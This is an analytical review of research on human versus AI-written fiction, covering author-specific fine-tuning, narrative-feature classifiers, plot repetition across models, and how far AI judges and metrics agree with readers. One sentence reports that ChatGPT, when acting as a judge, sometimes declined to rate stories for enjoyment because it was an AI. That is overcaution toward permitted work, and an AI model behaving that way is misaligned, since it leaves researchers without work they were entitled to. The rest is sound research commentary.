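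The number of stories each person read may also matter. The experts rated 431 stories each, and the general readers about 14. A reader may find the first story set "in the heart of a bustling" city atmospheric and the tenth formulaic. The AI judges presumably scored each story without remembering the previous ones, so they wouldn't have grown tired of the formula either. Some of the gap that looks like an effect of training could therefore come from repetition. Researchers could test this by giving experts only 14 stories, or by giving general readers all 431.

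### Training a model on one author's books

Chakrabarty and colleagues also showed trained and general readers the same texts, then changed how the machine texts were produced. In the first part, the graduate writers and the three prompted models imitated 50 well-known authors. Each author had three human excerpts, each paired with an excerpt by a different model, for a total of 150 pairs.

For the second part, the researchers chose 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each one's books. They bought the e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage, and the copy learned to turn the descriptions back into the author's words. The researchers left out of the training the passages that the writers had been asked to imitate. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each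 of the three human excerpts for that author, making 90 pairs.

For each question (quality and style), three of the 28 writers and about 20 of the 516 general readers judged each pair.

| Question | Readers | Odds ratio, prompted | Machine chosen | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | Machine chosen |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quality | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Quality | General | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
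| Style | Trained | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Style | General | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The percentages come from the statistical model's predicted choices and follow the square-root rule given earlier. By that rule, the "six- to eight-fold" preference the researchers describe for human excerpts over prompted ones means that trained readers chose the human excerpt about two and a half times as often as the prompted one.

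The averages for prompted models combine very different results. When judging quality, trained readers chose excerpts by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro 19 percent of the time and excerpts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43 percent of the time. The margin of error for Claude includes an even split. Trained readers' strong dislike of machine prose in 2024 therefore depended partly on which model wrote it.

The fairest way to measure what fine-tuning added is to compare GPT-4o before and after it. Among trained readers, GPT-4o's share of the quality choices rose from 19 to 58 percent. Among general readers, it rose only from 62 to 70 percent, because they already chose the prompted version most of the time. The comparisons aren't perfectly matched, because the figures before fine-tuning cover a set of 50 authors and those after it cover a different set of 30.

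After fine-tuning, both groups came to favour the machine-written excerpts, but general readers still did so by a wider margin than trained readers. An earlier analysis with fewer general readers had found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, but the larger sample showed one.

### How secure is the trained readers' verdict?

The preference for fine-tuned excerpts on quality is the least certain of the four fine-tuning results, with a 95 percent interval of 52 to 64 percent. The interval accounts for variation among readers but not among excerpts, and the trained readers' 270 judgements cover only 30 machine excerpts. A different excerpt from each model could have moved the figure by more than the interval suggests.

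The trained readers agreed well with one another (kappa of 0.67), with any two giving the same verdict on about 84 percent of pairs. The machine's 58 percent share therefore reflects fairly clear wins for the machine on some pairs and for the human writer on others, rather than a mild preference for the machine on every pair.

Readers' preferences varied by author. When judging quality, they chose the machine's imitation of Cheryl Strayed 93 percent of the time and its imitations of Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee 49 percent of the time. General readers made 63 of the 72 judgements for each author, so these figures mostly reflect their preferences. The figures are also rough because each depends on a single machine excerpt, which may have been unusually good or bad.

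Only one imitation clearly failed on style. Readers chose the machine's version of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte's style 18 percent of the time. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it*, co-author Paramveer Dhillon suggests that Tulathimutte's two published books gave the model too little to learn from, and that his internet slang and sudden changes of tone are difficult to copy. The experiment offers little support for the first reason, since the amount of training text made no detectable difference across the 30 authors. The second is plausible, although all three trained readers who judged one pair for quality preferred the machine's imitation, and two of them praised its narrative voice.

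The researchers also selected and copy-edited the fine-tuned excerpts, but apparently not the human ones. They regenerated any output that copied phrases from the books or left out part of the brief, then had GPT-4o correct grammar, spelling, awkward wording and "logical inconsistency". One of the human excerpts that readers saw still contained the misspelling "fanatasizing". The machine's advantage therefore comes from fine-tuning plus some selection and copy-editing, and readers might have chosen the human excerpts a few more times if those had been edited too.

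### Did clichés make the difference?

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of typical machine mannerisms, especially clichés. Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts, 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones (one out of 30) and none of the human ones. In the prompted condition, trained readers were much less likely to choose an excerpt with a high Pangram score, while general readers showed no such aversion.

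The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things is explained by a third. Suppose readers choose an excerpt 10 fewer times in every 100 when it has a high detector score, but only 8.4 fewer times when the excerpts being compared have equal amounts of cliché. Clichés would then explain the difference of 1.6 choices, or 16 percent of the drop. The researchers measured clichés by having Claude list them, keeping those that two team members independently accepted, and dividing their total word count by the length of the excerpt.

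Clichés accounted for 16.4 percent of the statistical link before fine-tuning and 1.3 percent afterwards, which is indistinguishable from zero. Before fine-tuning, all three text features in the analysis together accounted for 25.4 percent, leaving about three quarters of the trained readers' aversion unexplained. With that much unexplained, the analysis doesn't support the researchers' statement that the reversal happened because fine-tuning removed quirks such as clichés.

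Another problem is that nearly all human excerpts had detector scores close to 0, and nearly all those from prompted models had scores close to 1. Finding that trained readers avoided high-scoring excerpts is therefore almost the same as finding that they preferred human writing. After fine-tuning, nearly all human and machine excerpts had low scores. With so few high scores, a 1.3 percent share of whatever penalty remained doesn't mean much.

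The trained readers' written reasons are better evidence that style mattered. One set of excerpts retells a Junot Díaz scene in which a man who has cheated on his fiancée takes her on a trip to win her back. The prompted version by Gemini 1.5 Pro ends with the narrator explaining that he has broken her trust and feels guilty. A trained reader complained that it "tells us basically exactly what conclusions to draw". The fine-tuned version ends with the line "That night, you hear her crying in the bathroom." All three trained readers preferred this version to the human imitation for style, and one praised it for leaving questions unasked.

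Dhillon similarly describes the trained readers as especially sensitive to over-explained emotion, stock metaphors and unearned smoothness, while general readers gave more weight to clarity and flow. The wording of the quality question may have encouraged general readers to do so, since everyone was asked to consider how well ideas flowed, how natural the writing was and whether it achieved its goals, with no mention of originality.

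A reader can also spot clichés and over-explanation within a page, which is probably why a model trained on short passages could learn to avoid them.

### What an excerpt can't test

In excerpts of up to 450 words, fine-tuning an already outdated model on one author's books was enough to remove trained readers' dislike of its prose, so trained readers don't always recognise and dislike machine writing. These results don't refute the *New Yorker* judges' complaints about endings that trail off or characters who vanish, because excerpts are too short to show those faults.

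The machine also didn't have to invent any events, because both sides worked from an outline. In Tulathimutte's scene, a man dreads coming out by email, gets mild and friendly replies, and sinks into what he calls his "Year of Damp Feet". That phrase appears in the human, prompted and fine-tuned versions. One trained reader praised the fine-tuned excerpt for its disappointment and anticlimax, which Tulathimutte had invented.

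The contest also suited the machine in other ways. It had trained on all of an author's available books, while the brief gave the human writers 20 excerpts. The writers also had to use somebody else's voice and events, and may do better work when they can choose both.

Dhillon is fairly confident that models will also be able to imitate an author's voice in longer work, but he thinks handling plot, character and pacing across a whole book is a harder problem, which the team is now studying. For now, he expects a person to direct the model scene by scene. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81, compared with $25,000 for a human writer, but the $81 doesn't include the time of the person directing the model.

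A novel assembled in this way could have convincing sentences on every page and still lack an overarching plot. Researchers comparing story structure have found differences between human and machine fiction that remain after the style is edited.

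## How human and machine stories differ in plot, time, emotion and originality

Researchers can compare the stories directly, without asking readers for reasons. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compares 61,608 human and machine stories by their narrative features, such as the order of events, the number of subplots and who resolves the conflict. These features describe how a story is built rather than how it is worded.

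### How StoryScope compares stories

The human stories are 10,272 published short stories from Books3, a dataset of pirated books. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each one and wrote a prompt that could have led to it, keeping the main characters, the setting and the direction of the themes. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) then each wrote a story from the prompt. Apart from 24 refusals, every prompt has one human story and five machine ones. The stories average about 5,000 words, so they have room for subplots and flashbacks, unlike five-sentence stories about photographs.

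To find the features, the researchers set aside 600 stories, six for each of 100 prompts. GPT-5.1 filled in a form for each story, with headings such as characters, events and time, so that the next steps would depend less on wording. It then compared the six stories for each prompt and proposed questions that might distinguish them, such as whether the narrator speaks to the reader. The researchers merged near-duplicates, which reduced the 408 questions to 304. Gemini 3 Flash read every story in full and answered all 304 questions about it with yes or no, an option from a list, or a score.

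Two people checked 240 of the answers, covering 12 stories. They agreed with Gemini (average kappa 0.84) more than with each other (0.74), so on these items Gemini was about as reliable as a person. But there were 304 questions, so at least 64 of them had no answers checked.

The researchers then trained a classifier to tell human stories from machine ones using only these answers. They removed 47 features related to style and kept 257. On stories from prompts not used in training, the classifier's macro-F1 was 93.2 percent.

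F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of stories labelled "human" that really are human, and recall is the share of human stories that get the label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for human stories and the F1 for machine stories. It suits this test because machines wrote five out of six of the stories. A program that labeled every story machine-written would be right 83 percent of the time, but its F1 for human stories would be zero and its macro-F1 about 45 percent. The StoryScope classifier scored 88.6 percent on human stories and about 98 percent on machine ones.

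Style features alone gave a macro-F1 of 85.8 percent, while the best programs that worked from the raw text reached at least 99.7 percent. Narrative features are therefore not the most accurate way to detect machine writing, but they are useful because they let people see which storytelling choices differ.

### Measured differences and the annotators' reasons

The annotators in the photo-sequence test had mentioned world knowledge, an overarching plot, emotion and creativity. These are the closest measurements in StoryScope:

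| Reason | Measurement | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| World knowledge | Names specific works or authors | 47% | 24% |
| Plot | Has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Plot | Jumps in time (1–5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| Emotion | Mostly names feelings outright | 29% | 8% |
| Emotion | Mostly shows feelings through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Creativity | Mean rarity percentile | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The match is weakest for world knowledge. The annotators who rejected the vengeful pumpkin were probably judging plausibility, and a story can mention Dickens and still have an impossible plot. The number of books named in a model's stories also doesn't measure how many it could name. Vague echoes of other works appeared in 72 percent of machine stories and 50 percent of human ones.

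Measurements of plot partly contradict the annotators' complaint that machine stories lack an overarching plot. The machine story about the office party had five unrelated scenes, but the machine stories in StoryScope were more unified than the human ones. The chain of cause and effect from the opening incident to the ending scored 4.20 out of 5 for continuity in machine stories and 3.92 in human stories. Human stories had more subplots, flashbacks and changes of location, and their protagonists were more often morally ambiguous (59 percent against 38 percent). By these measures, stories by the 2026 models do have an overarching plot, but often no subplots.

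Length could explain some of this, since the stories by Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi averaged only about half as many words as the human ones. But the researchers singled out features whose gaps were consistent across all five models, including Claude and GPT, whose stories were slightly longer on average than the human ones. The classifier also did equally well on a set of human and machine stories of similar length.

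The machine stories expressed emotion mainly through physical sensations. Where a human author might write that a character was afraid, the models tended to describe a tight chest and cold sweat. Writing teachers often recommend showing a feeling instead of naming it, and models may have learned to apply this advice almost everywhere. But the machine stories stated their ideas outright more often than the human ones did. The narrator explained the theme in 52 percent of human stories and 77 percent of machine ones, and characters' dialogue included philosophical debate in 34 and 59 percent, respectively. This explicitness fits the *New Yorker* judges' complaint about missing subtext better than it fits any of the four reasons from the photo test.

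The researchers measured a story's creativity by treating its features as coordinates and calculating its average distance from the 25 most similar stories. The average human story scored higher than 71 percent of all stories, and the average machine story scored higher than 49 percent. Among the six versions written to each prompt, the human story scored highest 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent expected by chance.

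The comparison somewhat favours human stories because the collection has five machine stories for every human one, so a typical machine story has more machine stories near it. Human stories were also about a fifth more spread out around their own average, which the unequal numbers don't explain. Individual human and machine stories still overlap a good deal, and the rarest 1 percent of the test stories included 42 by people and 41 by machines. Rarity is only one part of creativity, since a story with a random mixture of features would be rare without being good.

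In the paper's table of results, human stories have an average score of 0.67 on a scale for breaking the fourth wall, and machine stories average 0.39. The paper's text reports these averages as how often the stories do so, 67 and 39 percent, which makes them easy to misread.

### Editing the style

Russell and colleagues tested whether better prose would hide the differences by having Gemini revise 278 of its own stories, rewriting the parts that contained clichés, purple prose, redundant explanation and other common faults of machine writing. The classifier's macro-F1 fell only from 95.5 to 93.9 percent.

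This is good evidence that the classifier doesn't depend on stock phrases. It is weaker evidence about how hard the plots would be to fix, because Gemini edited short spans of text and wasn't told to add a subplot or change the order of events. The test also covered only one model, editing its own work. Fine-tuning on an author's books removed most signs of machine style from short excerpts and might change narrative features too, but the test didn't include it.

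### Happier stories and earlier climaxes

Earlier research had found that human and machine stories differ in the shape of their whole plots. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, collected 819 film synopses from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write a synopsis for each film from a disguised title, the opening situation and the genre. Sixteen annotators, all trained in English or experienced in analysing stories, studied 440 of the human and machine synopses, which averaged about 700 words. Three annotators read each one.

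They sorted the synopses into seven story arcs, which trace the rise and fall of the main character's fortunes. The most common human arc was "Man in a Hole", in which somebody gets into trouble and out again, and GPT-4 used it more than half the time. Less cheerful arcs almost disappeared:

| Arc | Human | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Riches to Rags (steady fall) | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus (fall, rise, fall) | 9.3% | 1.7% |
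| Rags to Riches (steady rise) | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The annotators also marked five turning points: the opportunity that starts the story, a change of plans, a point of no return, a major setback and the climax. Human and machine synopses reached the first three at similar stages, but GPT-4 introduced the setback and climax too early and tended to resolve both quickly.

Tian and colleagues estimated suspense from the main character's feelings. They had GPT-4 describe those feelings with three adjectives for each sentence, then used a dictionary of emotional ratings to convert the adjectives into intensity scores. The human synopses scored higher than the machine ones, especially in the second half. The measure is indirect because a scene in which a man calmly eats breakfast above a bomb would score low, even though the reader would worry about him.

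A more direct measure is how hard the ending is to guess. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model predict each story's ending 100 times after every sentence. In the last fifth of stories from *The New Yorker*, 61 percent of the guesses were wrong, compared with 22 percent for stories by ten models near the top of a creative writing leaderboard. For two collections of amateur stories, the figures were 31 and 38 percent. Most of the gap between professional authors and machines therefore also exists between professionals and amateurs.

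### Plots that repeat

A machine-written plot can seem original until someone reads more by the same model. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", in which a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

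To measure such repetition, the researchers divided a story into short segments. At each point, they had a model write 20 new continuations of the story so far, and GPT-4 checked whether a later event from the original appeared in them. The "Sui Generis" score for segment i is

SGᵢ = −Σ λʲ ln pᵢⱼ / Σ λʲ

where pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations that contain a similar event when the model has seen only the first j segments. The sums run over every earlier point in the story. The constant λ is 0.9, so early points count for more, because an event that a model produces from the opening alone is especially predictable.

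An event scores 0.69 if half of the continuations at every point contain it, and 3.00 if one in 20 does. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so events that appear in no continuations apparently receive 13.82, the score for a share of one in a million. Going from one in 20 to none therefore adds more than ten points, and a story's average depends heavily on how many of its events the model never reproduces.

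Xu and colleagues scored the originality of 100 human stories, half from a Reddit writing forum and half summaries of television episodes, and of stories that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same openings or prompts. The human stories scored much higher, more than six points above Llama 3's. A model may repeat itself more than it repeats a person, so the researchers also scored some of Llama's stories against continuations by GPT-4. The scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit stories, so the two models evidently used many of the same events.

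The scores also fell sharply after a surprising segment more often in machine stories than in human ones, which the researchers link to rushed endings. Tian and colleagues had noticed the same rushing in GPT-4's film plots.

None of this shows how often two people would repeat each other. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested that with 44 prompts from the same Reddit forum. Each prompt had two popular human stories of 200 to 300 words, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that the second writer was unlikely to have copied the first. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, also wrote two stories for each prompt. An automatic method then judged which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a third. It agreed with human annotators 82 percent of the time.

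When one option came from the same model as the original story, the method usually chose it 80 to 90 percent of the time. When people wrote both the original and one of the options, it chose the human option only 30.8 percent of the time, so a person's story usually resembled a machine's more than another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the largest models write something close to an average human story.

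The comparison isn't quite even, because the two human stories had different authors while the same model wrote both machine stories. One person answering a prompt twice might also repeat a plot. But stories by different models were alike too. When the original was machine-written, the method chose a human-written option over one by a different model only 9 to 17 percent of the time.

Models repeat themselves most obviously when given almost no instructions. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small current models using requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. About half had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias.

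Those words are rare in published fiction. Hamilton and Mimno searched the stories used in post-training OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public. Post-training is the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. The words were more common in the parts of the data used to reward preferred answers, which may have given a few stories an outsized influence. They speculate that this training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, but they haven't tested the idea.

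### Attempts to increase variety

Asking models for variety has limited effect. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier machine stories for a prompt and told them to write something as different as possible, but the new stories still resembled one another much more than they resembled human ones. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, helped only a version of OLMo that had not yet had preference training.

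GPT-4 wrote more varied stories when it was given more specific instructions. When Tian and colleagues assigned it a story arc, annotators judged the resulting sets of stories more varied overall 68 percent of the time, and chose the sets written from ordinary outlines 23 percent of the time. But GPT-4 followed the requested arc only 54 percent of the time on average, and had particular trouble with stories of decline.

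Further training can also make a model's stories more varied. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, first trained two small models on more fiction. They then had each model write ten stories per prompt and rewarded it for varying the genre, tone, style and names. Stories earned this reward only if they passed a basic quality check, so nonsense wasn't rewarded for being varied.

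Human stories written to the same prompt had an average distance in meaning from one another of 0.297. The new training method raised Llama's figure from 0.125 to 0.226, or from 42 to 76 percent of the human level, and Gemma's from 42 to 60 percent of that level. Three people also rated sets of five stories by Llama. They gave the new method 3.87 out of 5 for variety, compared with 2.82 and 2.95 for two other training methods, and its quality score equalled the higher of the other two. However, they did not rate any human stories. Ten stories could also differ in genre, tone and names while their plots stayed much the same.

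### Why a difference is not a defect

StoryScope's classifier separates human stories from machine ones, but this doesn't show that readers prefer either. A program could also separate British novels from American ones by their spelling without showing which readers prefer. StoryScope designed its questions to find differences, and no readers rated the stories.

Some of the differences may come from the design of the comparison. The human authors didn't work from the prompts, which a model reconstructed afterwards. A short prompt usually leaves out minor characters and side plots, and if it states a theme, that may lead the models to explain it. A fairer test would give people the same prompts, as the Reddit forum does.

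The human stories had also been published, so editors had selected them and probably asked for changes, while the models wrote theirs in one attempt. Some of the human stories, including "The Yellow Wallpaper" and "The Legend of Sleepy Hollow", date from the nineteenth century, when writers addressed the reader directly more often. Part of the gap in direct address may therefore be between periods rather than between people and machines.

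A model's stories also depend on how researchers use it. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, describes 11,800 stories that Rettberg and Wigers generated with one model and one prompt. Most follow a person in a small town who settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. But Elkins reports that the same model can write very different fiction depending on the prompt and working method, so a fault in these experiments isn't necessarily a limit of the model.

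### Which differences affect preference

The best evidence that structure affects preference concerns setbacks and climaxes. Tian and colleagues had annotators rank three machine-written versions of a story. The model wrote one from an ordinary outline, another after planning the point of no return, the setback and the climax, and the third using a setback and climax from a human plot.

| Version | Ranked best overall | Ranked worst overall |
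|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary outline | 13.5% | 60.7% |
| Turning points planned by the model | 43.8% | 19.1% |
| Setback and climax from a human plot | 44.9% | 22.5% |

Both versions with planned turning points did much better, and human-invented events had no clear advantage over the model's own. Machines wrote all three versions, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of readers' preference for human stories comes from turning points. In later interviews, annotators also complained about relentlessly positive plots and conflicts that the characters solved by "talking it out". Most of the annotators had literary training, and general readers may like happy endings more.

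Researchers have also linked surprise to preference. Bissell, Paulin and Piper (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models*, define a good surprise as one that defies expectations but makes sense afterwards. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that four of Bissell and colleagues' six criteria for surprise correlated with readers' preferences, and that human-written endings beat machine-written ones on both surprise and preference in one comparison. The Sui Generis score has a weaker link to preference. It correlated at 0.55 with four people's ratings of how surprising each segment was, but these people rated only machine-written stories and weren't asked which they liked.

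Whether originality improves a story's ratings depends on the reader. In the experiment with stories of up to five sentences, experts gave higher marks to stories that differed from the rest, while general readers gave them lower marks. Also, someone who reads only one of the stories can't notice repetition between them.

The evidence on how readers respond to explained themes comes from trained readers' comments and their low marks for subtext, not from an experiment that changed only the explanation. There is no comparable test of whether readers care about the other StoryScope differences, including named books, flashbacks, subplots and feelings shown through the body.

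## Standard metrics and AI judges compared with human readers

StoryScope's features show how stories differ, but a developer may also need to know whether a new model writes better stories than the last one. Many researchers assess this with general-purpose metrics such as BLEU, or with AI judges, which are language models prompted to rate or compare texts. Both can agree with readers fairly well when some systems write much better than others, but they are far less reliable at choosing between two competent stories. Recent AI judges have also favoured machine-written stories more strongly than people do.

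### Six criteria and 72 metrics

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced HANNA, the dataset of crowd ratings mentioned earlier, to test story metrics. It contains 96 prompts from Reddit's writing forum, each with one human story and ten machine stories, one from each of ten systems, including GPT-2. Three crowd workers rated each of the 1,056 stories from 1 to 5 on six criteria based on social science research into what makes a good story.

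They then compared the ratings with 72 automatic metrics in two ways. For the story-level figure, they correlated each metric's scores for the ten machine stories on a prompt with the human ratings, then averaged the correlations over all 96 prompts. For the system-level figure, they averaged each system's metric scores and human ratings over the prompts, then correlated the two sets of ten averages. The last two columns give the best correlation any metric achieved, where 1 is perfect.

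| Criterion | Human stories | GPT-2 stories | Best metric, story level | Best metric, system level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevance to the prompt | 4.17 | 2.81 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Coherence (making sense) | 4.43 | 3.29 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Empathy (understanding a character's emotions) | 3.22 | 2.47 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Surprise (at the ending) | 3.15 | 2.21 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Engagement | 3.88 | 2.86 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
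| Complexity | 3.73 | 2.68 | 0.59 | 0.96 |

The high system-level figures are the best of 72 attempts to match only ten numbers, a test on which some metrics would do well by luck. Most metrics scored between 0.4 and 0.7 on a stricter measure of correlation. For most criteria, the correlations also fell sharply when the researchers removed a few systems. At story level, a simple measure of repetition predicted the coherence ratings better than any more sophisticated metric.

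The human ratings were unreliable. When three workers' ratings were averaged, their reliability, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.28 for surprise and 0.56 for complexity, so even a very good metric would have matched them imperfectly. Just three workers supplied more than three quarters of all the ratings.

The researchers left the human stories out of the correlations because those stories scored so far above the rest. The results therefore don't show whether a metric can be used to compare human stories with machine ones. Reference-based metrics couldn't have made that comparison fair, since they scored each story by its similarity to the human story, which matched itself perfectly. In one printed example, the human story has a BLEU score of 1.00 and two machine stories have 0.01 each.

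### Ranking systems and ranking stories

Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, repeated the test with four AI judges. The best of them, an open model called Beluga-13B, ranked the systems almost as well as individual human raters did, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.73. The best older metric reached 0.57. On individual stories, Beluga's ratings had a correlation of only 0.25 with people's, though none of the older metrics exceeded 0.18.

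These figures use Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.70 means the judges agree on the order of 85 pairs in 100, and a tau of 0.25 means they agree on about 62. By chance, they would agree on about 50.

A judge can rank systems perfectly and still be useless for ranking stories. Suppose three systems write three stories each:

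| System | People's scores | Average | Judge's scores | Average |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| A | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| B | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| C | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

The judge's averages are exactly right, but it gives each system's best story the lowest mark, and its correlation with people across the nine stories is zero. Real judges make less orderly mistakes, but scores that are too high and too low still mostly cancel out in an average. With 96 stories per system, the random error in the average is about a tenth of the error in a single score.

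Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same kind of story. If a judge adds half a point for polished prose, a system that always writes that way will average half a point too high, however many stories are scored.

Asking an AI judge to rate a story again doesn't correct such errors either, because it can be consistently inaccurate. Beluga's repeated ratings of the same story agreed with one another far better than different people's ratings did (0.80 to 0.93, against 0.28 to 0.56). Giving the judges the detailed guidelines that the crowd workers had used made their ratings correlate less with the workers' ratings. People checked 100 of Beluga's explanations and found that 31 percent made claims without pointing to anything in the story.

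Two of the AI judges had done well at ranking the older systems, so Chhun and colleagues then used those two judges instead of people to rate stories by newer models. One of them, Beluga, gave human stories an average of 3.42 and Llama-30B's stories 4.08, and the other judge produced a similar gap. The researchers concluded that models wrote short stories at least as well as people.

That conclusion needs more support, because no people rated the new stories. The AI judges had succeeded with systems whose best average human rating was 2.73 out of 5, about a point below the human stories. That doesn't show that they can compare human stories with those from much stronger models. The researchers suggest that AI judges may respond to formal quality, such as vocabulary and grammar, whichever criterion the prompt names.

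### How the error changed direction

A judge that responds to formal quality will agree with readers as long as the stories they like are also the more fluent ones. That was probably true when people competed with GPT-2. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, hired three certified English teachers to rate 200 human stories from Reddit and 200 by GPT-2, then put the same questions to several language models. This table shows how many points higher the human stories scored, on a scale from 1 to 5:

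| Attribute | Teachers | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grammar | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| How well sentences fit together | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.28 |
| Enjoyment | 1.19 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.97 | 1.27 | 0.38 |

Like the teachers, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, rated the human stories higher on every attribute. Two weaker models did not clearly rate either kind higher. The gaps in text-davinci-003's ratings were far smaller than in the teachers', and its ratings of individual stories correlated only weakly with theirs (0.12 to 0.43). ChatGPT came closer to the teachers on average, although its gap in grammar was much larger. One teacher objected that ChatGPT had counted punctuation errors as grammatical ones. ChatGPT also tended to give violent or rude stories low marks for enjoyment, and sometimes gave no enjoyment rating on the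 grounds that it was an AI.

By 2026, machine stories were much more fluent. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* used 100 human stories from the same Reddit forum and 100 machine stories of 200 to 500 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 20 each. A group of 115 people, from professors to readers outside academia, gave 441 sets of ratings without knowing who had written the stories. The AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, wasn't given this information either. It rated each quality in a separate conversation, so that its mark for fluency, for example, couldn't influence its mark for originality.

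| Quality | People: human stories | People: machine stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: machine stories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
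| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The AI judge scored machine stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, while people did so only on authenticity and elaboration. On six qualities, the judge gave every machine story full marks, so those scores couldn't show which of the five models wrote best.

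On average, people also rated the machine stories higher on every quality except surprise, though most of the differences could be due to chance. The judge therefore seems to have exaggerated a small preference more often than it reversed one. On eight of the qualities, the gap between its scores for machine and human stories was about twice as large as people's or more. On elaboration and overall creativity, its gap was no larger than theirs, partly because its scores for the human stories were already close to the maximum.

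The Llama judge favoured stories by other companies' models, and none of the stories was by a Llama model. Its bias is therefore better described as a preference for machine-written text in general than as "self-preference", the paper's term.

The AI judge's ratings of the human stories also correlated only weakly with readers' ratings. The correlation was highest for elaboration, at 0.31. It was 0.23 for overall creativity and almost zero, 0.01, for surprise.

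Each story had only about two human ratings, which limits how high these correlations could go. More than 90% of the participants were native Italian speakers and could choose to read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was partly judging machine prose, which may have hidden real differences.

The study used only one judge, but in the experiment with five-sentence stories described earlier, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 also favoured the machine stories, by a wider margin than general readers did.

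Standard metrics did no better than the judge. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's phrasing doesn't already appear on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with people's creativity ratings. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, had a weak negative correlation with most of the human ratings. Readers seem to have slightly preferred the more predictable stories, so a metric that rewarded unpredictability would have tended to favor the stories they rated lower.

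### Which people the judge agrees with

How highly an AI judge correlates with human ratings may depend on which humans did the rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowd workers.

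Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers weren't answering at random. But the experts' ratings didn't predict theirs either. The crowd's scores depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system wrote it, whereas the experts' scores did distinguish the systems. Using a judge 64 times larger raised agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left agreement with the crowd near zero.

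It isn't clear why the panels differed. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores before the second, while the crowd workers rated only once, so the procedure may matter as much as expertise. The AI judges agreed with the experts here, but with general readers on the five-sentence stories. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans and which texts.

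### Does training teach judges to like predictable stories?

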